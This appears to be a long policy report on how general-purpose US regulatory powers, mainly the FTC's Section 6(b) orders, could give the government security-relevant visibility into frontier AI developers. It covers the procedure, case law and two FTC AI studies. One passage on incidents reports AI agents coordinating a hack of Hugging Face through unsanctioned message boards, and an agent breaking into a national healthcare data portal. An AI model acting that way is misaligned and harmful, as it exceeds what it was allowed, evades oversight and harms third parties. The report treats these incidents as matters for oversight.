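# What general-purpose US regulatory powers reveal about AI companies

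## What a government would want to know, and which powers could tell it

Several US government bodies can make companies hand over information under laws that predate today's AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, can order reports and demand documents. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies, reviews foreign investment for national security risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules on what companies must tell investors. Although none of the three focuses on AI, their powers extend to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

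Frontier developers are commercial businesses, and some of what they build bears on national security. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as a step change in capabilities in its May 11, 2026 letter to President Trump, and described existing oversight as voluntary and led by the developers (*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026). Officials can learn what happens inside such a company only if the company tells them or a law compels it to.

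So far AI companies have mostly shared information with the government voluntarily. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists the main channels as developers' commitments to the White House and pre-release testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. At the start of June 2026, Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that a pending executive order might require companies to share new models with the government before release. According to one blogger's *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), the order Trump signed on June 2 instead created a voluntary scheme for developers to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies. California, New York and Illinois have meanwhile passed reporting laws written for AI.

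Voluntary arrangements may well give the government more information than a compelled report, since an engineer who wants to help can explain what a lawyer's written answer leaves out. But the company chooses what to share and can stop sharing, so the older, compulsory powers are worth examining. They should be measured by the security-relevant visibility they provide, meaning government knowledge of an AI company's capabilities, safeguards, incidents and foreign ties, early enough and in enough detail to act on a national security risk.

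People who want the government more deeply involved doubt that knowing what AI companies are doing is enough. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) compares AI labs to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs and argues that disclosure rules fall far short of what such sites need. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should take responsibility for the labs' security instead of leaving it to private business decisions. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, warned that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and shut out small firms. Whichever view is right, an official deciding whether to step in needs to know what is going on inside the company.

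### Seven things a security official would want to know

A government would want to know about an AI company's capability test results before release, the models that only its own staff use, its protection of model weights, safety and security incidents, training runs and computing capacity, foreign ownership and access, and insider threats.

Capability tests show, for instance, whether a model can find and exploit software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon. An official who sees the results early can warn the owners of vulnerable systems or ask the company to wait. The government may also understand the results better than the company does, because it can compare them with secret intelligence. *Beyond corporate promises*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, similarly suggests that the government's intelligence and long experience of cybersecurity could help AI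 companies protect their systems. The results are much less useful after release, and if the company has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

A company can also use a model without releasing it. In June 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune carried as *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). Such a system could do much of its work inside OpenAI, speeding up development of the next model, before any customer used it. A reporting duty that begins at release would not cover this internal use.

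Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to a user. They fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model without its developer and retrain it to drop its safeguards. CSET considers the most advanced American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could then quickly adapt them to its own ends. *After Mythos*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier, a lead that one successful theft could largely wipe out. An official would want to know who can copy the weights, how the company would notice, and whether anyone has tried. IAPS proposes that the National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence and defends government networks, offer developers help with detecting threats, but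 this help would be voluntary.

A government would also want to know about incidents, which the company nearly always learns of first. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes two from 2026. In one, hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large-scale hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In the other, an OpenAI agent broke into the data portal of Australia's universal healthcare system. The federation's account is second-hand and too brief to show whether another company's agents could do the same. To judge that, an official would need the logs, the instructions the agents had received and details of the safeguards that failed, all of which the developer holds.

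Computing capacity gives the earliest warning that a stronger model may be coming. Training a frontier model ties up a very large number of specialized chips for weeks or months, so an official who knows about a big training run is warned before there is anything to test. Capacity also limits how many copies of a finished model a company can run at once, which matters if the copies do research or look for security holes. A government would also want to know where the data centers are, because one abroad is under another government's authority. The companies' plans for more capacity are large and sometimes unusual. Axios reported that Google intended to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) describes SpaceX's purchase of xAI as part of a plan for data centers in orbit.

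Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI alone, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). Money on this scale comes from many places, and some of the world's largest pools of capital belong to foreign states. A foreign investor's access to information matters more than the size of its stake. A fund that holds a few percent and receives annual accounts learns little, but one with a board seat or a right to technical briefings could legally learn some of what a spy would have to steal. Foreign partners, contractors and data center operators can also have access without owning shares.

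The last risk comes from insiders. An employee or contractor with access to weights or training code can copy them, sell them or tamper with them, and War on the Rocks describes the labs as sites that rival intelligence services are already targeting. An official would want to know how a company vets its staff, how many of them can access the weights, and what happens when someone behaves strangely. But insiders are also among the best sources a government could have. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly, as Garfinkle describes. The policy proposal *Radical Optionality* calls for secure channels and legal protection for employees who report risks to public safety or national security. If a company monitors its staff closely enough to catch spies, it may also deter employees from reporting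 these risks to the government.

### Six questions for any information power

A power can look formidable in the statute book and still produce little that a security official could use. Six questions help to tell in advance:

1. Whom does it reach? A duty on companies with publicly traded shares misses a private lab, however capable its models.
2. What triggers it? Some powers need an event, such as a foreign investment or a suspected violation. An agency can use others whenever it sees a reason to.
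3. What may the agency ask? A right to any document on a subject is worth more than a right to a form with fixed boxes, provided the agency knows what to ask for.
4. How quickly do answers come? If IAPS is right about the seven to eight months, a report that takes a year may describe capabilities that China's developers have already matched.
5. Who may read the answers? The agency that collects them may lack the expertise to understand them, and confidentiality rules may stop it from passing them to one that has it.
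6. What happens on refusal? The company might face a court order, a fine or the loss of a deal. It might also face nothing at all.

CAISI's voluntary tests do well on some of these questions because they happen before release and AI specialists read the results. They do badly on the first question and worst on the last, because they reach only developers that agree to take part, and developers can legally decline. The general-purpose powers tend to have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since they can compel companies but were designed for other problems.

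### What the three authorities were for

Congress created the FTC in 1914, amid public alarm about the trusts that dominated American industry, to stop unfair methods of competition, and gave it the power to require reports from corporations. In 1938 Congress added unfair or deceptive practices to the FTC's remit, which is the basis of the agency's consumer protection work today. Two of the FTC's tools matter most for AI. A Section 6(b) order requires a company to answer questions in a written report, and the FTC can use one for a study without suspecting anybody of wrongdoing. A civil investigative demand (CID) is a subpoena for documents, answers or testimony in an investigation of a possible legal violation. Neither tool was created for national security, but a company's answer about how it tests its products may interest security officials.

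President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS by executive order in 1975 to monitor foreign investment, at a time when Congress was uneasy about oil-exporting countries putting their new wealth into American assets. In 1988 Congress gave the president the power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security, and CFIUS took on the job of reviewing them. It is the only one of the three authorities whose main job is national security. But it examines companies through deals, so when no foreign investor is involved, it ordinarily has no occasion to question a company, however dangerous the company's models are.

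Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929, to protect investors and keep the markets honest, largely by making companies disclose what a buyer of their shares would need to know. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, normally on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus for investors. SEC staff review the document and can ask for changes, but they do not vouch for it. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged the prospectus accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet", but they don't usually check its model weights.

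### Which developers have public shareholders

Securities law requires much more of publicly traded companies than of private ones. Until 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private and could choose what to publish about their finances, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams were already part of large listed companies.

SpaceX, which acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026, was the first to move toward a public listing. It filed confidentially with the SEC on April 1 and published its filing in May. Its shares began trading on June 12, in an offering that raised about $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*).

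Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT on Thursday, November 19, 2026. The company had filed a confidential draft on June 1, and Anthropic (2026) announced its public Form S-1 on October 26, so the SEC's staff had a version of the document nearly five months before outsiders could read the prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The stock opened at $111.50 and, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), closed at just over $97. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) confirms the date and that the IPO was the largest on record.

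| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company (Alphabet) | Google's shares have traded since 2004 |
| Meta | Listed | Shares have traded since 2012 |
| xAI | Part of a listed company (SpaceX) | SpaceX's shares have traded since June 12, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Listed | Shares have traded since November 19, 2026 |
| OpenAI | In registration, still private | Announced a confidential filing on June 8, 2026; plans to list in 2027 |
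| Thinking Machines Lab | Private | In talks with private investors |

The last row represents younger developers that can still raise large sums without going public. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that the company, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion.

OpenAI has started the process of going public, but its filing is confidential, so the public can't read it, and the company controls the pace. In June it said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and told Fortune that, with so much happening on safety, this was an "ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects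 to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Altman's reason for waiting may be a good one, but it means that concern about safety has delayed the date on which OpenAI must begin reporting to the public.

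## How the FTC orders companies to report under Section 6(b)

OpenAI can put off reporting to public shareholders by staying private, but Section 6(b) of the FTC Act applies to private and listed companies alike. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title, lets the FTC require annual or special reports, or written answers to specific questions, about a company's organization, business, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies and people. That list covers nearly everything a security official would want to know. Test results and break-ins come under conduct and practices, and foreign investors come under relations with others.

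### Which companies must answer

The FTC can order reports from any person, partnership or corporation whose business affects commerce, except banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers (businesses such as telephone companies that must serve everyone). It may study the insurance business only when a congressional committee asks. Among the frontier developers, only xAI comes close to an exemption, because its owner, SpaceX, also sells satellite internet. But a federal appeals court held in 2018, in a case against AT&T, that the carrier exemption covers only a company's carrier services. On that reading, the FTC can still question xAI about its models.

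Even an exempt company may have to report if the FTC needs its answers to investigate an industry that isn't exempt. In a study of AI, for example, the agency could probably ask a bank about its loans to data centers.

Nonprofits are a more important gap. The Act counts an organization as a corporation only if it does business for its own profit or that of its members (FTC, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are for-profit public benefit corporations, so they qualify. A nonprofit that tests models for them, such as the evaluator METR, probably doesn't. The FTC would have to get METR's findings from the developer's files.

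Since a study requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, the FTC can question any of these companies simply to understand the industry. To investigate unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC's own rules require it to use CIDs rather than these orders, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023). If a study of chatbots found signs that a company had deceived its users, staff would have to open an investigation and send a CID to follow up.

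### From the vote to the published report

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) shows how the procedure works. The FTC sent it to companies that offer AI companions, which are chatbots that can play the part of a friend or adviser.

The process begins with a vote by the commissioners. On September 10, 2025, the three then in office adopted a resolution authorizing compulsory orders about the advertising, safety and data handling of these products. The resolution did not need a judge's approval. It states the inquiry's purpose, so a company that thinks a question strays too far will compare the question with the resolution.

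The FTC then serves the order on each company, and the deadline is counted from the date of service. The companies had 45 days to file their reports. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2021), for a study of supply chains, set the same deadline.

Companies and FTC staff start negotiating almost at once. Within 14 days of service, each company had to tell staff whether it held all the information requested and, if not, who did. The agency's rules also require a meeting in roughly the same period, and the company must bring people who know its records. The 2025 order encourages companies to propose narrower searches. They have good reason to, because the order's definition of a document includes drafts, Slack messages and work-related material on employees' own phones, and a company that took every request literally could spend months collecting files. Senior staff can agree to changes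 in writing without going back to the commissioners, and can extend the deadline if the company is making satisfactory progress.

How much the government learns depends heavily on these talks. A company's engineers know which records would be revealing, while the FTC's lawyers may not. If FTC staff accept a summary of a company's safety tests in place of the underlying results, a specialist won't be able to check the summary against those results later.

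The company then files its special report. An official who prepared or supervised the report must swear to it, and the company must explain why any answer is incomplete. It may withhold legally privileged material, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, but must list each item in enough detail for FTC staff to judge whether it is privileged. Privilege could matter a good deal after a security incident, because companies often have outside lawyers run the internal investigation. The lawyers' account of what went wrong may be privileged, although the facts of the break-in are not.

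The 2025 order also covers only information that a company has or controls, so it would not make a developer run new tests. A developer that never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon could truthfully answer that it has no results.

FTC staff then compare the answers, ask the companies follow-up questions and write a report, for which the statute sets no deadline. The FTC may publish nothing, or it may publish what it thinks the public interest requires, except trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It promised the AI companion companies that it would report such information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

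### Why studies usually stop at nine companies

The Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 1980 to spare the public needless forms, discourages the FTC from sending the same questions to more than nine companies. A federal agency that puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies within twelve months generally needs clearance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), although civil investigative demands (CIDs) are exempt. The agency must publish its plan and take comments for 60 days, then submit the plan to OMB, which takes comments for another 30 days and has up to 60 days to decide. If the agency skips this process, nobody can be penalized for ignoring its questions. The FTC's commissioners can vote to override an OMB refusal, but only after going through the process.

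The FTC went through clearance for its study of patent assertion entities, firms that buy patents mainly to demand payment from alleged infringers. It announced the plan in September 2013 and got approval in August 2014. In the meantime, anyone who expected an order could read the proposed questions.

Most of the FTC's recent studies have stayed below the threshold. It sent orders to nine social media and video companies in 2020 and to nine retailers, wholesalers and manufacturers for the supply chain study in 2021. Its study of pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen who negotiate drug prices for health plans, began with six companies in 2022. In 2023 the agency added three purchasing organizations connected to them, for a total of nine.

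Nine companies are probably enough for a study of frontier developers alone, since there are so few of them. Nine would barely be enough for a study of the whole supply chain, from chip makers and cloud companies to the developers and the contractors with access to their systems. The FTC could send different questions to different kinds of companies, or run several studies one after another, but the answers would then be harder to compare.

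### What the courts allow

The courts were once much more suspicious of this kind of inquiry. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the agency wanted to inspect all the letters and telegrams that two tobacco companies had exchanged with their wholesale customers during 1921, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that courts should not lightly assume Congress had authorized "fishing expeditions" into private papers, and that the FTC needed some reason to think the papers were relevant. Although the case concerned access to files rather than written reports, it encouraged companies to resist both.

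In *Federal Trade Commission v. Claire Furnace Co*, 22 coal and steel companies challenged orders to file monthly reports about their business. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit in 1927 without deciding whether the orders were lawful. It reasoned that the companies had sued too early, because they could raise all their objections if the government ever took them to court for not reporting. The surest way for a company to get a judge to review an order was therefore to refuse to report and wait for the government to sue.

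The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, an appeals court had backed the order, and the producers had reported that they had complied. About four years later, in 1947, the FTC ordered them to file new, much more detailed reports on their prices and terms of sale, though it had no evidence that any of them had resumed the old practices. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, arguing among other things that the FTC was on a fishing expedition.

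The Court assumed for the sake of argument that it was, and ruled for the FTC anyway. Justice Robert Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects that someone is breaking the law, or simply because it wants to be sure that nobody is. An order is valid if it meets three conditions:

- The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
- The demand is not too indefinite.
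- The information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

Jackson also rejected the objection that the FTC had never used Section 6 this way, because an agency doesn't lose a power by leaving it unused. So it wouldn't help a frontier developer to argue that Congress wasn't thinking about AI in 1914.

A developer's best argument would probably be that the FTC lacks the authority. The FTC deals with competition and consumer protection, and a company could object that a study of, for example, how well it protects model weights from Chinese spies belongs to another part of the government. The FTC could reply that Section 6(b) covers a company's business and practices without mentioning consumers, and that it has long brought cases over poor data security. A court would probably side with the agency if the resolution tied the questions to customers or competition. A study purely for national security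 would be riskier, and the salt case doesn't settle whether the FTC could require companies to answer one.

The Court added that judges could expect a company to ask the FTC for better terms before complaining to them that an order was excessive. The two salt companies hadn't done so. Today a company does this by filing a petition to limit or quash the order, which must:

- follow a meeting with staff, and normally raise only the issues discussed there;
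- reach the FTC within 20 days of service, or before the deadline for the report if that is sooner;
- run to no more than 5,000 words, not counting evidence and attachments.

The commissioners rule within 40 days on a petition to limit or quash a 6(b) order. They or their recent colleagues voted to send the order, so a petition is more likely to narrow it than to cancel it. The petition and the ruling become public, except for any confidential parts.

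A petition gives the company more time by pausing the deadline for the questions it challenges. Suppose a company has 45 days from service to respond, files a petition on day 20, and the commissioners reject it on day 60. They must then set a new deadline for the challenged questions. If they gave back only the 25 unused days, those answers would be due on day 85 instead of day 45.

### What refusal costs

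A company that ignores an order faces a fine that is tiny for the AI industry. The FTC sends a notice of default, and if the company still hasn't filed 30 days later, it owes a penalty for each further day. Congress set the penalty at $100 a day in 1914, and the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) lists the current maximum as $698. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts because the yearly update depends on October price data, which the government had failed to collect during a shutdown.

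For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The quarter had 92 days:

- **A year of penalties:** 365 × $698 = $254,770
- **Anthropic's revenue per day:** $17 billion ÷ 92 = about $185 million
- **Anthropic's revenue per second:** about $2,140
- **Time to take in a year of penalties:** $254,770 ÷ $2,140 = about 119 seconds

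Two minutes of Anthropic's revenue would cover the penalty for refusing to report for a year. If the original penalty of $100 a day had kept pace with consumer prices since 1914, it would now be a little over $3,000 a day, and a year's refusal would still cost Anthropic less than ten minutes of revenue.

Lying in a required report is much riskier than staying silent, because a willful false statement is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The company officials who swear to these reports therefore have good reason to make sure every sentence is true, but less reason to volunteer anything the FTC didn't ask about.

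The main risk for a company that refuses to report is a court order. The FTC can sue in federal court, or ask the Justice Department to do so, and the judge will apply the three conditions from the salt case. If the FTC's order meets them, the judge will order the company to file. If the company still refuses, the FTC can ask the judge to hold it in contempt. The $698 limit doesn't apply to contempt fines, so the judge can set whatever amount seems likely to make the company comply, and can also jail executives who obstruct compliance.

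Such fines can grow quickly, as they did in a dispute over a criminal search warrant. In February 2023, a federal judge in Washington held Twitter in contempt for failing to hand over data from Donald Trump's account on time. The fine was $50,000 for the first day and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and paid $350,000, more than the FTC's penalty would total over a year. On the same schedule, the fine for the thirteenth day alone would be $204.8 million, more than Anthropic's daily revenue.

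But getting a court order takes time, and a company can appeal. In the mid-1970s the FTC ordered several hundred large manufacturers to report their finances separately for each line of business. Many of them fought the orders, and the FTC didn't win the main appeals court ruling until 1978. A developer that resisted for even half as long could release several new models before it had to answer questions about the first. Most companies avoid an open fight and respond slowly instead. When the FTC published its first findings on pharmacy benefit managers in July 2024, two years after the first orders, it complained that some companies still hadn't finished responding and threatened to take them to court.

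### How long earlier studies took

| Study | First orders | Companies | First findings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent assertion entities | Late 2014 | More than 20 | October 2016 | About 2 years, after 10 months of clearance |
| Social media and video streaming | December 2020 | 9 | September 2024 | 3 years 9 months |
| Supply chains | November 2021 | 9 | March 2024 | 2 years 4 months |
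| Pharmacy benefit managers | June 2022 | 6, later 9 | July 2024 (interim) | 2 years 1 month |
| Surveillance pricing | July 2024 | 8 | January 2025 (initial) | 6 months |

These are long waits for the AI industry. IAPS estimates that the American lead over China in AI is seven to eight months, and the social media study took about six times as long. The FTC sent its questions almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and published the findings almost two years after.

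The study of surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set different prices for different customers, was much quicker. Staff published what they had three days before a new administration took office, although the study was not finished. This suggests that at least some of the delay in the other studies was by choice.

The published reports also make the FTC look slower than it is, because its staff can start reading as soon as the answers arrive. If a company meets the 45-day deadline, the agency may learn something important within two months of sending the order, even if the public waits three years. For national security, the publication date matters much less than when an official who understands the answers first reads them.

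The FTC could also save time by asking the same questions regularly. Section 6(b) allows annual reports as well as special ones, and since the 1960s the agency has published regular reports on cigarette sales and advertising, using figures collected from the largest manufacturers. If it did the same with frontier developers, the two sides would settle most arguments about definitions and formats in the first year. The answers would still describe the previous year's models, unless the FTC asked for reports more often or required a special report before each major release.

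## What the FTC's two AI studies asked and found

The FTC does not collect regular reports from frontier developers, but it has sent them orders for two one-off studies. In January 2024 it began examining the investment deals that large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had made with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it began studying chatbots that people use as companions, mainly out of concern for children. Recipients of the orders across the two studies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Neither study was about national security, but some of the questions were close to what a security official would have asked.

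### Five questions about three deals

The FTC sent the 2024 orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The orders concerned Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied information until September 2024. The agency's technology staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on January 17, 2025.

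The staff kept the questions narrow because they expected the deals to change quickly. Each company had to provide:

- every agreement behind the deal, and its reasons for making it;
- details of its influence over its partner's decisions on products, prices and staff, including regular meetings and board seats;
- studies of the deal's effects prepared for senior managers;
- senior managers' papers since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and competition in cloud computing and AI;
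- everything it had given other governments, including foreign ones, in inquiries into these subjects.

The answers to the request about foreign governments could be useful to a security official because they would show what officials abroad had already learned about American developers. The European Commission and competition authorities in Britain and France were looking into some of the same deals. The staff report lists their inquiries but doesn't describe what the companies told these authorities.

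### What the cloud companies got for their money

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's promised spending on its partner's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

These figures come from company announcements and press reports. The FTC had demanded the contracts, but it could not publish their confidential terms. Even by the public figures, much of the money was to go back to the investors. Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested. It had also promised Amazon $4 billion, which matched Amazon's first $4 billion investment, and the table leaves out any promise made in return for Amazon's second $4 billion. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it was risking little, since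 it could resell the computers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

The cloud companies also stood to gain if the developers succeeded. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft was entitled to a portion of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. More than one partnership also shared revenue, but the FTC blacked out the details. Some companies had considered that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright, while others were less keen on the idea.

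FTC staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. In October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. The public therefore learned more about this basic question of ownership from the companies' announcement than from the FTC's compulsory study.

The cloud companies also had influence beyond ownership. Executives at one or more of them had a right to consult with or advise their partner, and at least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024 and was to keep receiving information from OpenAI after giving up the seat. One person had served on both companies' boards at the same time for more than three years. The FTC noted that the cloud companies used these rights to varying degrees, and it didn't show that any of them controlled a developer's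 daily work.

The contracts limited the developers' choices more directly. OpenAI used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the developer could neither release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud nor keep a much better version for its own customers. A cloud company with such a clause must prepare to host each model, so some of its employees probably learn of a release well before the government does.

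### What the deals revealed about computing power

In return, the developers got computing power, often at a steep discount. Google advertised about 56 percent off some AI chips for customers who committed to three years. The FTC found that some discounts within the partnerships were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but the public version of its report doesn't give their size. Staff couldn't tell how they compared with discounts other big customers negotiated privately.

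Chips were scarce at the time. One cloud company complained in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding them. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity. Such documents help show which developers could get enough chips for a large training run.

The cloud companies also learned what their partners would need later. One of them described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI infrastructure, a phrase the FTC repeated in a blog post on the findings. Such forecasts help a cloud company decide where to build data centers and what to put in them. A security official with access to the forecasts would have warning of large training runs months or years ahead.

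This is probably the study's most useful information for national security, and it was a by-product of an inquiry into whether the cloud companies had an unfair advantage over their rivals. The FTC didn't ask the developers for a schedule of their training runs, so its staff saw only what happened to be in management papers about the partnerships.

### Who else could see the developers' technical secrets

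The study came closest to discussing how models are protected when it described what the partners shared with each other. The FTC found that cloud companies could get detailed specifications of the most advanced models and details of how they were built, tested and deployed. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology, in some cases with a right to test it or sell products based on it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

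Employees passed on much of this knowledge. In at least one partnership, each company could place employees in the other's teams, and those employees might spend most of their working time there. One respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Developers and cloud companies also designed chips together, which required the developers to explain what their models needed.

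At least one cloud company could use the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Training on a model's outputs is a cheap way to copy some of its abilities without having its weights. One company's internal document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

The FTC treated all this as a competition problem, since each of the three cloud companies was building its own AI products. But every additional company with access to a developer's secrets also gives spies another place to look for them, even if the developer vets its own staff carefully. An official who had read the answers would therefore know which companies outside OpenAI and Anthropic needed watching.

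The official would not know how well those companies guarded what they received. The FTC asked who had access to what, but none of its five questions covered how the partners stored model weights or screened embedded engineers, or whether anybody had tried to steal anything. It also asked nothing about foreign investors or foreign staff.

### What the FTC blacked out

FTC staff read documents that named the companies. The published text refers only to "at least one" cloud company or "one respondent", and many of the specifics are redacted. Readers can learn, for instance, that a cloud company had a say in some of its partner's decisions and that engineers moved between companies, but not which decisions or which companies.

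The study covered only five companies, so even a small detail from the FTC could have given away a trade secret. The redactions also have a security benefit, because a public list of the cloud engineers who worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI would have been very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

But they make the report much less useful to anyone in government who has only the public version. An official who reads its 40 pages will have a good idea of what to ask, for example about a company's embedded engineers, but very little idea of which company to call.

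### Two commissioners told readers to distrust the conclusions

All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, but two objected to part of it. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC announcement that such partnerships could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of what they needed and expose sensitive information. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman three days later, thought the study was too small to support such predictions.

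In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) accepted that a quick study made sense, because a slow study of AI would have been out of date. He also thought that the companies' documents had added valuable detail to what was already public. But he objected to the report's fifth section, on "areas to watch", which discusses how the deals might affect competition. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad claims about the industry's future, and that readers should skip the section or treat it with great skepticism.

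Ferguson had a point, since the staff themselves wrote that judging the effects on competition would require evidence from companies outside the study, and that this was beyond the report's scope. But a reader who followed his advice would miss evidence in the disputed section, such as quotes from the internal document about cloning and from another in which a cloud company hoped to learn the "art" of refining models from its partner.

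*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) shares Ferguson's objection and also proposes asking whether contracts between cloud companies and developers might include terms that restrict what users can say or see. Neither commissioner called for questions about theft or foreign access. Ferguson did raise the national interest, but he feared that heavy regulation would drive AI development to hostile countries.

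### The findings led to little visible action

The staff report does not find that anyone broke the law. In their blog post, the FTC technology staff suggested six subjects for further work, including contract terms, the cost of switching chips, and the ways a cloud company might favor its own models. Another, which has some bearing on security, is how the cloud companies share information among the teams that invest in AI, build it and sell computing power. Studying this would show how far a developer's secrets spread once a partner has them.

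Lawyers disagreed about what would follow. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), published the week after the FTC's report, treated the report and the commissioners' statements as a guide to later antitrust cases. In August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain under the new administration. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over any of the three partnerships. In late 2024 it reportedly opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that includes cloud computing and AI, but it hasn't said whether the study contributed.

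The study took less than a year, but one of its main facts was soon out of date. Four days after the report came out, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have the first chance to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity instead of an exclusive right to do so.

### The chatbot orders cover far more than companion apps

For the second study, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm that chatbots may do to children and teenagers. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta owns Instagram, so the orders reached six corporate groups. Anthropic, which had received an order in the earlier study, did not receive one in this study.

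The FTC defined "companion product" more broadly than the name suggests, as any program that uses generative AI and can imitate human conversation, for example by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment. This seems to include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so a frontier developer would have to answer questions about its main product.

"Negative impact" is even broader. It means any actual or potential adverse effect connected with a product's outputs, use, design or software. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon as well as one that encourages a teenager to self-harm. But a company will probably interpret the term in light of the study's purpose and focus on its users' welfare. FTC staff who work on consumer protection have little reason to press for information about other harms.

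The order is narrowed further by its definition of a user as a person who is in the United States, or whom the company presumes to be there. The definitions of inputs and outputs depend on this one, so many of the questions would not cover a foreign intelligence officer who used ChatGPT from abroad to plan a hack, unless the officer had made the connection appear to come from the United States.

### Owners, products and promises

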